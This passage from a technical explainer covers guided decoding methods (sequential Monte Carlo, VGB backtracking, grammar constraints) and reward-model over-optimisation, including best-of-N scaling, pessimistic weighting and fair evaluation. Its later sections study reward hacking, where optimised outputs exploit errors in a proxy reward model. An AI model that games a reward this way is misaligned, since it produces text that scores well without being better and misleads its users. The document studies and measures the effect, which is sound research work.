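The critic has one advantage over an ordinary reward model because it was trained on unfinished responses from the model it guides. In tests on several text generation tasks, Liu and colleagues found that the search produced better text than ordinary decoding from the PPO-trained model. But the critic predicts an average reward, not a soft value, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that such critics barely beat chance at ranking steps in mathematics. Models trained with GRPO have no critic to reuse. The search also takes a lot of compute. With 50 rounds per token, a 128-token response can take 6,400 passes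 through the model instead of 128.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo also keeps several partial responses but decides at random which ones survive. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse the standard version, which starts with N empty responses:

1. Let the base model extend each partial response by one token or block.
2. Give each extended response a weight equal to its new score divided by its score before the extension.
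3. Draw N responses from this set with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete, then return one at random according to the final weights.

The method scores each partial response with an estimate of its prefix value and each finished response with the true $e^{r/\beta}$. The table shows one round with four partial responses.

| Response | Old score | New score | Weight | Chance per draw | Average copies |
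|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 8% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 0.33 |

The four draws might return two copies each of responses 1 and 3. The copies then diverge, because the base model extends each one separately.

Response 3 gets more copies than response 1, although its new score is lower, because the weight is the ratio of the new score to the old one. Earlier rounds already used the old scores to decide how many copies to make, so weighting by the new score alone would count the same merit twice. Over a whole response, these ratios multiply to the final score divided by the initial score, which is the factor the tilted target requires.

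The initial score multiplied by the average weight from each round (1.5 in this one) gives an estimate of the normalising constant $Z$ that is right on average. Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the output and the target is at most half the average relative error of this estimate. If the estimate is off by 10% on average, the distance is at most 0.05.

Resampling removes weak candidates but also reduces variety. After many rounds, all N responses may descend from one early prefix and share its mistakes. Some systems therefore resample only when the weights are very uneven. They measure the unevenness by the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. It is 2.7 in the example and would be 4 if all the weights were equal.

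Several methods train such scores, or twist functions, for resampling. Zhu and Lu describe SIXO, which trains a classifier to tell prefixes of target responses from prefixes of base-model responses. With equal numbers of both, a perfect classifier's odds for a prefix equal its probability under the target divided by its probability under the base model, which is the prefix value divided by $Z$. In the two-token example, the first token is a with probability 5/6 under the target and 1/2 under the base model, so the odds for the token a are 5/3, which matches its prefix value of 5 divided by a $Z$ of 3. Examples from the target are hard to get, since sampling from it is the original problem. Zhao and colleagues' contrastive twist learning estimates the averages it needs by weighting or resampling base-model text.

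### How many partial responses it takes

The guarantee that Golowich and colleagues prove depends on two quantities. One is the step-level coverage $C$, the largest ratio of target to base probability for a single next step. The other measures the scorer's error at step $t$:

$$D_t = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\hat V}{V}\right]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{V}{\hat V}\right] - 1.$$

$\hat V$ is the score, $V$ the true prefix value, and both averages run over prefixes of $t$ steps drawn from the tilted target. $D_t$ is zero if the scores are right up to a common factor. If they are twice too high for half of these prefixes and exact for the rest, it is 1.5 × 0.75 − 1, or 0.125. For a response of T steps, the total variation distance between the output and the target is at most

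$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\left(T + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sqrt{D_t}\right).$$

The bound requires scores to be accurate only on average, so a few prefixes can be scored badly. But it requires an impractical number of partial responses. With perfect scores, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes two million of them for 100 steps and a coverage $C$ of 2, or 25,000 for five long blocks and a coverage of 10.

Part of this requirement is unavoidable in sequential Monte Carlo. Golowich and colleagues prove that even with perfect scores, the number of candidates must grow at least as fast as the square root of T. A one-pass decoder with the same scores samples the target exactly with one candidate. Sequential Monte Carlo needs more because the base model extends the candidates without using the scores, and resampling then selects among them by their relative scores.

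Their modified algorithm avoids this competition. It draws a partial response from the current set, extends it, and accepts the extension with probability proportional to the ratio of new to old score, repeating until it has accepted N extensions. This removes the factor $C$ and the first term in the bracket, T, from the bound, though a limit on how much the score can rise in one step still affects the running time. With perfect scores the algorithm is exact for any N, and with N = 1 it is the one-pass decoder.

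Some growth with length is unavoidable for every method that fixes its set of candidates at each step without using scores from later steps. Theorem 3.9 of the paper assumes a step-level coverage of 2 and scores within a factor of about 20 of the true values. For sufficiently long responses, no such method can guarantee a distance below 1/3 with at most

$$\frac{\log T}{4\log\log T}$$

candidates. The formula gives only 1.3 for a million steps, so it has little practical force. What it establishes is that scores within a constant factor of the truth, which sound adequate at every single step, cannot support a method of this kind with a fixed number of candidates at all lengths.

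### Deleting tokens with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), works on one response and can delete its last token. From the prefix $y_{1:t}$, it chooses its next move with probabilities proportional to these weights:

$$\text{delete } y_t:\ \hat V(x,y_{1:t}), \qquad \text{add } v:\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x,y_{1:t})\,\hat V(x,y_{1:t},v).$$

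The method cannot delete a token when the response is empty, and it can only delete the last token when the response is finished. The version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse also leaves the response unchanged half of the time, for mathematical reasons.

In the earlier example with three candidate tokens, the weights for adding a token sum to 1.6. If the current prefix has its correct score, also 1.6, VGB deletes the last token half of the time. The deletion probability rises to 56% if the scorer has overrated the prefix at 2 and falls to 38% if it has underrated the prefix at 1. VGB thus uses the next step's weights to adjust for errors in the previous score. This helps even when the score arrives one token late. In the earlier example of such a delay, one-pass guidance had no effect, but VGB would delete a wrongly chosen zero 65% of the time and a one 41% of the time.

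The rule reaches the right distribution because it is a random walk on a weighted tree. Give the branch between $y_{1:t}$ and the prefix one token shorter the weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:t} \mid x)\,\hat V(x,y_{1:t})$. A walk that picks each branch in proportion to its weight makes the moves above, since the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:t} \mid x)$ cancels. In the long run, the walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its branches. A finished response has only one branch, with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$ if the final reward is exact. So the finished responses appear in the tilted target's proportions, however wrong the scores for unfinished ones are.

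How long this takes depends on how accurate those scores are. Theorem 4.1 assumes that the final rewards are exact and that every prefix's score is within a factor $\kappa$ of its true value. A walk of about $T^2\kappa^4$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, then comes as close to the target as the user wants, provided that it stops at a finished response. The $T^2$ arises because, with accurate scores, the walk is equally likely to move forwards or backwards, so it needs about 10,000 moves to get 100 tokens ahead.

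The walk is also usually partway through a response. With exact scores, it spends a fraction 1/(2T) of its time at finished responses, or 0.5% for 100 tokens. Restarting until it stops at a finished response raises the total to about $T^3$ steps, and a modified walk that stays longer at finished responses brings this back to $T^2$. Because the moves must run one after another, 128² moves take five and a half minutes at 50 moves per second, while sequential Monte Carlo finishes 128 rounds in under three seconds if there is enough hardware to extend all its candidates together.

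A second theorem doesn't require the exact final reward, only scores that are accurate on average. Its guarantee is weaker. For responses that make up most of the target's probability, it limits how far VGB's probability can fall below the target's. With 100 steps and near-perfect scores, the guarantee for 90% of the target's probability still allows a response to be up to 48,000 times less likely than it should be. If the rewards of finished responses are available, the user can run VGB repeatedly and choose among the results.

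Both averages in this theorem are over prefixes from the tilted target, but scorers normally learn from the base model's rollouts. Rohatgi and colleagues show why this difference matters with an example that uses strings of 40 binary digits. The scorer's average relative error over base-model prefixes is about one in a million. Yet its scores contain no information about how to complete openings that are rare under the base model but likely under the target, and no method that relies on the scores alone can find the string that has half of the target's probability. A low test error on ordinary samples is therefore poor evidence that a scorer can guide a search. The test should include prefixes of responses that scored well.

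### Why the cost can be polynomial or exponential

VGB can tolerate scores that are wrong by a constant factor. In Zhu and Lu's analysis, the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the response length T unless the scorer's one-step inconsistency, called the Bellman error ε, is of order 1/T. Both results are correct because they limit different errors.

Suppose a scorer overrates every prefix on one branch by 10% for each step that remains. Any two neighbouring scores disagree by only 10%, but 100 steps before the end the score is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, times too high. VGB's condition excludes this scorer because it limits each score's total error, whereas a limit on ε alone allows it. Zhu and Lu's worst cases rely on such compounding. If ε is at most 1/T, the accumulated factor is at most $(1+1/T)^T$, which is below 2.72. Zhu and Lu's condition then implies VGB's,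 and both results give polynomial complexity.

The reverse does not hold. The earlier scorer that overrated prefixes ending in the token a by 10% has an ε of about 0.05, but its errors do not accumulate from one score to the next, so VGB handles it with little extra computation. Zhu and Lu's bound for sequential Monte Carlo includes the factor $(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}$, which is about $4 \times 10^{12}$ for this scorer and 100 steps. The bound greatly overstates the difficulty when errors do not accumulate.

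Zhu and Lu also analyse a way of correcting one-pass guidance without deleting single tokens. The system writes a complete guided response, then another, and randomly decides whether to replace the old one with the new. The probability of replacement depends on the final rewards and on how strongly the guidance favoured each response, which compensates for the scorer's bias. The method resembles QAlign, except that a prefix scorer guides each new response and the system always writes it from the beginning.

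The table compares how the computation bound in each guarantee grows with the number of steps T. It leaves out logarithmic factors, the required accuracy, and other factors such as coverage and vocabulary size. All four guarantees assume exact final rewards.

| Method | Condition on the scorer | Growth with length |
|---|---|---|
| VGB | Every score within a constant factor | T³ moves in sequence, or T² with the modified walk |
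| Sequential Monte Carlo | Bounded average error | T² candidates, T rounds |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with random restarts | Every score within a constant factor | T candidates, T rounds per attempt |
| Guided responses, accepted or rejected | One-step inconsistency of order 1/T | T³ |

### Experiments with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB mainly on how well it reproduces the target distribution. In the bracket task described earlier, they compared VGB with block-by-block decoders that made a similar number of queries to the base model. No setting of those decoders was better than VGB on both accuracy and the number of distinct correct answers. On 12 other unusual openings, once the scorer had trained for a few rounds, VGB matched the target more closely than one-pass guidance did and needed fewer queries than rejection sampling of whole responses.

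For a more realistic task, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-0.5B to write test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. They ran each method 20 times, collecting 1,000 valid test cases each time, and compared these with the target distribution.

| Measure | VGB | One-pass guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the distribution of lengths (lower is better) | 69.8 ± 8.0 | 92.2 ± 6.6 |
| Share of distinct test cases | 37.4% ± 0.3 | 37.0% ± 0.4 |

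The difference in lengths is about twice its standard error, and the difference in distinct cases is less than one standard error. One-pass guidance matched the types of object in the test cases slightly better, but that difference is also within the margin of error. The benefit on this task is therefore modest. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that some lengths are harder to generate than others, which biases a decoder that cannot go back.

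On an artificial task where the scorer could judge only some positions well, VGB found a correct response in less time than one-pass guidance, and its advantage grew with length. In most of the other tests, it took more computation. The implementation stopped as soon as the walk reached a finished response, which saves time but loses the theoretical guarantee. All of these tests used small models and short outputs, so they provide little evidence about long documents.

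### Experiments with sequential Monte Carlo

Golowich and colleagues first tested their theory where they could calculate the true prefix values. The base model was Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt and the target was the same model with another, so a prefix's value was the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. With 32 candidates, the sampling error was larger when the prompts led to less similar text and when the researchers distorted the scores more, as the bound predicts. The error fell as they added candidates and stayed below that of best-of-N.

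Sequential Monte Carlo improved accuracy on mathematics, but the theory did not explain why. A small Qwen2.5 model, guided by a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, attempted Math500, a set of 500 competition problems. The researchers ran sequential Monte Carlo and best-of-N 100 times on each problem, with N = 32 for both. Sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. This per-problem result is more informative than a higher average, which could include large losses on some problems.

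Golowich and colleagues then varied how sharply the process reward model distinguished good from bad prefixes and, for ten problems, estimated how far the resulting scores were from the true prefix values. Scores further from the true values often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively, even if they also remove some right ones.

For example, suppose there are two equally common kinds of correct solution, and the scorer underrates one kind by a factor of 1,000 while rating the other correctly. The error measure $D_t$ is then about 250, which makes the bound useless. But if the scorer also gives wrong solutions scores of almost zero, nearly every answer will be correct. Such a scorer is good enough for someone who needs one right answer, but not for someone who wants varied test cases or an accurate sample.

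*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds lookahead to sequential Monte Carlo. The system keeps 16 partial responses and extends them in blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics or 64 for code. When resampling produces duplicates with low rewards, it proposes a new last block for each. It uses two rollouts from each version to help decide whether to accept the change. The method requires no training, but it uses existing process reward models or unit tests. Its target distribution also raises the base model's probabilities to the fourth power, which favours responses that are already likely under the base model.

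The table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in mathematics (Math500), programming (HumanEval) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Method | Math500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Best-of-N | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.2% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 71.0% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
| With lookahead and rewriting | 79.0% | 87.8% | 38.4% |
| Model trained with GRPO on mathematics | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

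The programming results need the most caution, because unit tests both guided the search and graded its output. To the extent that the tests were the same, the search could use its final grade to choose what to generate. The best-of-N figures come from earlier work. In a separate comparison on HumanEval, best-of-N chose the response with the highest probability under the base model, without using the tests. Best-of-N with the same tests would have been a fairer comparison.

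The comparison between the two versions of sequential Monte Carlo is more reliable because both used the same rewards and the same number of partial responses. Lookahead and rewriting added 6 to 9 percentage points on this model. They also take more computation, but on 82 of the programming problems, the plain version levelled off at 73% even with extra computation, while the full method reached 94% with about 144,000 tokens per problem.

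More elaborate search did not always improve accuracy. With DeepSeek-Math-7B on the science questions, sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, solved 43.0%, compared with 42.4% for the full method. The difference is too small to rank them, so the full method's 16 candidates, reward model and rollouts brought no measurable benefit there.

### Grammars and other hard constraints

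Some tasks require text that obeys a formal rule, such as SQL syntax or a JSON schema. A program can often check unfinished text against the rule, so no trained scorer is needed. The usual method, locally constrained decoding, sets the probability of every forbidden next token to zero, rescales the rest and samples. Every response then obeys the rule, but the responses do not follow the tilted target, which here is the base model's distribution restricted to valid responses.

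Suppose the base model starts with x or y equally often, and the grammar allows both. After x, only 1% of the model's probability goes to tokens that the grammar allows, compared with 99% after y. Among the model's valid responses, 1% therefore start with x. Locally constrained decoding still starts with x half of the time and then has to continue with tokens that are very unlikely under the model, so the text is valid but often strange.

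Sequential Monte Carlo can correct this by weighting each partial response by the share of probability that the grammar left available. Of 100 candidates, about 50 start with x and 50 with y. After the second token, each candidate starting with x has a weight of 0.01 and each starting with y has a weight of 0.99, so the x group has 0.5 of the total weight of 50, or 1%.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their system applies fast checks, such as a grammar, to every candidate token. It uses slower ones, such as running partial code, only to weight and resample the partial responses. They tested it on writing Python code for data science, writing database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules. Small open models guided this way outperformed models more than eight times their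 size, and the researchers attribute the gains to a closer match with the target distribution.

VGB can correct the same bias by going back. To write a 32-token sentence without the letter e, Rohatgi and colleagues gave every valid prefix of $t$ tokens the score $\alpha^{32-t}$, where α is a guess at the chance that the base model gets through one more token without an e. This score requires no training. They measured a pass rate of 6 in 10,000, which implies an average α of about 0.79. With that α, VGB goes back 45% of the time from a prefix where 95% of the next token's probability is allowed, and 72% of the time where only 30% is allowed, so it tends to leave openings that force the model into awkward words. GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting sentences more coherent than those of locally constrained decoding, the standard method, for a wide range of α, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher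 probabilities.

### Text can be rewound, but actions often cannot

Beam search, sequential Monte Carlo and VGB all need to return to an earlier prefix or copy it. This is easy when the output is only text. When a language model acts as an agent, its output includes commands that change something outside the text, such as sending an email, and deleting a command's tokens does not reverse its effects. Keeping several candidates causes the same problem, because 16 partial responses that each place an order result in 16 orders.

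If the agent works inside software that the developer controls, such as an isolated container or a test database, the system can save the software's state with each prefix and restore both. Otherwise the search has to finish before the agent acts. For example, the system can write and revise twenty drafts of an email before sending one, but the scorer has to predict the recipient's reaction because no rollout can include the real reply. A similar limit applies when users read a response as the model writes it, because VGB may delete words that they have already read and acted on.

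## Checking that the output improved and not only its score

Guided decoding raises a reward model's score, which is only an estimate of quality. The score can therefore rise without the text improving, and the highest-scoring responses include those the reward model overrates most. Further optimisation may keep raising the score while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

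### How more samples find more mistakes

Suppose a base model writes a good answer to some prompt 10% of the time. Another 0.1% of its answers are confident and well laid out but wrong, and the rest are plainly wrong. Good answers have a true quality of 1 and all others 0. The reward model gives 1 to good answers and 0 to plainly wrong ones, but it gives 2 to the confident wrong ones.

| N | Average reward of best-of-N | Average quality |
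|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 44 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

Quality peaks at N = 44. With that many samples, there is almost always a good answer, and there is a confident wrong one only 4% of the time. With 5,000 samples, there is nearly always a confident wrong answer, and best-of-N returns it. The reward rises throughout, so someone who watched only the reward would keep increasing N. Testing the reward model on random pairs of responses would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because only one pair in 500 contains a confident wrong answer.

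Sampling exactly from the tilted target does worse here. Its share of good answers peaks at 62.5%, at β ≈ 0.29. At that β, one extra point gives each confident wrong answer 30 times the weight of a good one. Unlike best-of-N, the tilted target depends on the size of the scores, so sampling from it exactly also reproduces the reward model's errors in those sizes.

### The rise and fall of true reward

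Collecting human judgements for thousands of settings is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its preferences as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, optimised responses against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

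The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain from best-of-N followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at zero when $d$ has doubled, which means four times the divergence. If a proxy's peak were at 2.5 nats, about best-of-32, the whole gain would be gone at 10 nats, about best-of-60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted a different curve, $d(a - b\log d)$.

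Simple noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, a response that scores 4 points above average has an expected true reward 2 points above average. Responses with higher scores are therefore still better on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that other kinds of error must be involved. The confident wrong answers described above are one possibility, since that error affects only the top of the scale.

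Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the feedback consists of $M$ comparisons, of which a fraction $p$ of the responses are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ is the allowed divergence, then no method can gain more than

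$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit on $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about any others. Even someone who knew the exact rewards of those responses could do no better than pick the best relevant one. Optimising beyond a divergence of about $\log(pM)$ therefore has no further information to use. For best-of-$N$, the divergence is roughly $\log N - 1$, so under this rule $N$ can grow in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

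Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. With noise-free labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks. A line in $\log M$ did almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the difference was not significant, so the exact form remains open. Either way the returns are small, since going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 25%. The assumption that rewards are independent is also strong, because a real reward model can learn from one response about similar ones.

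### How far best-of-N can be trusted

Huang and colleagues ask how much true reward an algorithm must lose when its reward model is imperfect. They measure the error of the reward model $\hat r$ on the base model's own responses:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big],$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. The regret is the gap between the average true reward of some better policy $\pi^c$ and that of the algorithm. Coverage here is the average, over responses from $\pi^c$, of the ratio $\pi^c/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Written $C$, it is at most the response-level coverage used earlier, which takes the largest ratio, and often far smaller.

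For any algorithm, and any coverage $C$ of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a problem on which the regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. More computation cannot remove this loss. Because ε is an average, it can be small even when the error is large on a few responses. If ε is 0.05 and all the error falls on 1% of the base model's responses, the error there is 0.5. A policy that writes only those responses has a coverage of 100, so $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{100} \times 0.05$, which is also 0.5.

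For best-of-N, leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

$$R_{\max}\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon,$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The term $C/N$ shrinks as the samples become more likely to include a good response. The term $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$ grows because best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as the base model does. The average squared error on the responses it returns can therefore be N times as large as on ordinary ones.

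With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and $R_{\max}$ = 1, the two terms balance at N = 100, where each is 0.1. At N = 10,000, the error term is 1, the entire range of the reward. The lower bound for these numbers is of order $\sqrt{10} \times 0.01$, or 0.03, so best-of-N may get much less reward than is achievable even with the best N. Huang and colleagues prove that these losses can come from best-of-N itself and not from a loose analysis. On some problems, its regret grows like $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$, and on some it cannot fall below the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for any N, while the best possible algorithm reaches the order of ε.

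### A more cautious way to weight responses

The trouble with N is that it sets both the number of candidates and the strength of the optimisation. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two, with a parameter γ for the strength:

1. Sample N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ for which the average of $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\gamma\}$ over these responses equals one.
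3. Sample new responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to this weight, and return the first one accepted. If all N fail, return one more ordinary sample.

The weights come from replacing the KL divergence in the RLHF objective with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared ratio between the two distributions and so heavily penalises making rare responses common. The weight grows linearly with the reward, whereas $e^{r/\beta}$ grows exponentially. In the example with confident wrong answers, γ = 0.1 puts the cut-off just above 0. Each confident wrong answer then gets only about twice the weight of a good one, and 98% of outputs are good, a higher share than with best-of-44. That share stays the same as N grows, because extra samples only bring the output closer to a fixed distribution.

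Choosing γ still matters. At γ = 0.01, the share of good answers falls to 89%, and at γ = 0.001 the algorithm returns only confident wrong answers. With γ close to $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, the algorithm reaches the best possible regret up to a constant factor, but users rarely know $\varepsilon$ or $C$.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on mathematics and science questions with four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with InferenceTimePessimism before the slash and best-of-8,192 after it.

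| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU (maths and chemistry) | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the weakest reward model. Best-of-8,192 was less accurate there than a single ordinary sample, while the cautious version was about as accurate as one. The error is about 1 point for each GSM8K figure and 4 to 6 points for the others, so most of the remaining differences could be chance. The comparison also favours the cautious version, because the table uses the best γ but a fixed, very large N, and tuning N would have reduced the difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-N should do well anyway on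 right-or-wrong tasks, because the average and largest coverage ratios are the same for them.

### Finding the peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares over-optimisation with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The main theorem is that the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. If it rises and then falls, the best selection strength is the one at the peak.

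The theorem states this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose quality is 1 for responses whose proxy score lies between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-N has an average quality of 0.09 at N = 1, 0.70 at N = 20, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and almost 1 at N = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That is plausible for many reward models, but a user should check it by measuring quality at values of N well past the first drop.

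The HedgeTune tuning method needs a set of responses with both proxy scores and true scores, and the true scores might come from a stronger but slower judge. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the setting where slightly stronger selection would no longer change the average true reward. It works for best-of-N, soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson. Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Best-of-Poisson chooses N at random each time and comes within 0.007 nats of the tilted target when the rewards are percentiles.

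In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only on the 5% of responses it scored highest, where a higher score meant lower quality. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature had a 10% higher true reward than plain best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs. When a proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, the best setting was no selection. The method finds one setting for a whole set of prompts, but the best setting for an individual prompt may differ.

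### The most that a reward can rise

The amount by which the tilted target raises the average reward has an exact formula. Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that it equals

$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big].$$

For every response, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $r$ minus a constant. Averaging this equation under each distribution and subtracting the results gives the formula. In the two-token example, each divergence is 0.55 nats, so the gain at β = 1 is 1.10. A direct calculation gives the same gain, since the probability of ab, which has a reward of 2.2, rises from 1/4 to 3/4.

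For normally distributed rewards, this result agrees exactly with the older rule that the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. Paes and colleagues present it as disproving that rule, but the rule is better seen as a special case.

A second form of the result is more useful in practice. The gain in any measure of quality $q$ equals its covariance, over base-model responses, with $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. A user can sample from the base model, score the samples with both the reward model and an independent judge, and subtract the judge's plain average from its average weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. The difference estimates the gain that a perfect sampler of the tilted target would achieve at any $\beta$, before anyone builds a guided decoder. If the estimated gain is zero or negative, better decoding won't help. Paes and colleagues found that 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though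 small values of $\beta$ need more.

They compared the limit with actual methods on summarisation and on avoiding harmful answers. Best-of-N, with N up to 10,000, stayed close to the limit throughout, while PPO and GRPO gained much less reward at the same divergence. A more elaborate decoder therefore has little room to beat best-of-N on reward at a given divergence, though it may reach a similar reward with less computation. The comparison used the reward model's own scores, so it doesn't show which outputs people would prefer.

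The same paper explains why small errors matter more under strong optimisation. The tilted target exponentiates the reward model's errors along with its scores, so a smaller β magnifies them. Averaging several reward models can reduce such errors. If only one of four overrates the confident wrong answers by 2 points, the average score for those answers is 0.5, and best-of-N no longer prefers them to good answers.

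Paes and colleagues prove that when the scores of $n$ reward models are averaged, the loss of true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The proof assumes that the reward models are independent and that their errors average to zero on every response. But reward models trained on the same preferences are likely to share mistakes. If all four score the confident wrong answers too highly, their average will too. Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

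### Why finer control can make things worse

Best-of-N can exploit errors in the reward model only to a limited extent, because it can return only responses that the base model samples. Suppose a worthless response has a probability of one in a trillion, and the reward model scores it 3 points above every other response. Best-of-1,000 would return it about once in a billion attempts, but the tilted target at β = 0.1 gives it a probability of 91%. A decoder with accurate prefix values would build it token by token, since each token might be only moderately unlikely. In this case, a more accurate prefix scorer leads to worse output.

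Divergence adds up in the same way. Choosing the best of eight complete responses moves the output at most 1.2 nats from the base model. Choosing the best of eight candidates at each of 128 tokens can move it 154 nats, and best-of-N would need more than $10^{67}$ samples to diverge as much. The reward model was trained on ordinary responses, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on text this far from the base model's usual output.

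A prefix scorer learns the reward model's errors and adds its own, because it has to predict the reward model's score from unfinished text. The decoder uses these predictions at every step. In the earlier illustration, one token changed the soft value by 0.1 on average and the scorer was off by 0.3. If a decoder picks the highest-scoring of eight such candidate tokens, the winner scores about 0.45 above average but is only 0.045 better, so nine tenths of the apparent gain is error.

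A less accurate scorer does not always give worse answers. On Math500, Golowich and colleagues often got more correct answers when the scores were further from the true prefix values, so only a test of the finished text can show whether a particular system helps.

### A fair test

**A judge other than the guiding score can show whether the output improved.** A program that checks the answer is best where one exists. Otherwise, people can compare responses without knowing which system wrote them, or a reward model trained on different data can compare them. A second reward model trained on the same preferences may share the first one's errors. With 400 comparisons and no ties, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so detecting smaller differences takes more comparisons.

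**A fair comparison with best-of-N uses the same total computation, including scorer calls.** For example, a 7B base model might write a 128-token response while a 7B reward model scores ten candidates for each token. If the reward model reuses its stored calculations, the two models process 1,408 tokens in total. Best-of-N processes 256 tokens per response, half for writing and half for scoring, so the fair comparison is best-of-5. If the reward model rereads the response for every candidate, the total is about 83,000 tokens, and the fair comparison is best-of-323. The evaluation should report waiting time and the computation for training the scorer separately.

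**The baselines should include best-of-N and a fine-tuned model.** Best-of-N should use the same reward model, so that any difference comes from the guidance. The fine-tuned model should learn from the same feedback. It also needs tuning, because a checkpoint from after its quality peaked would be too easy to beat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even with a correction for length.

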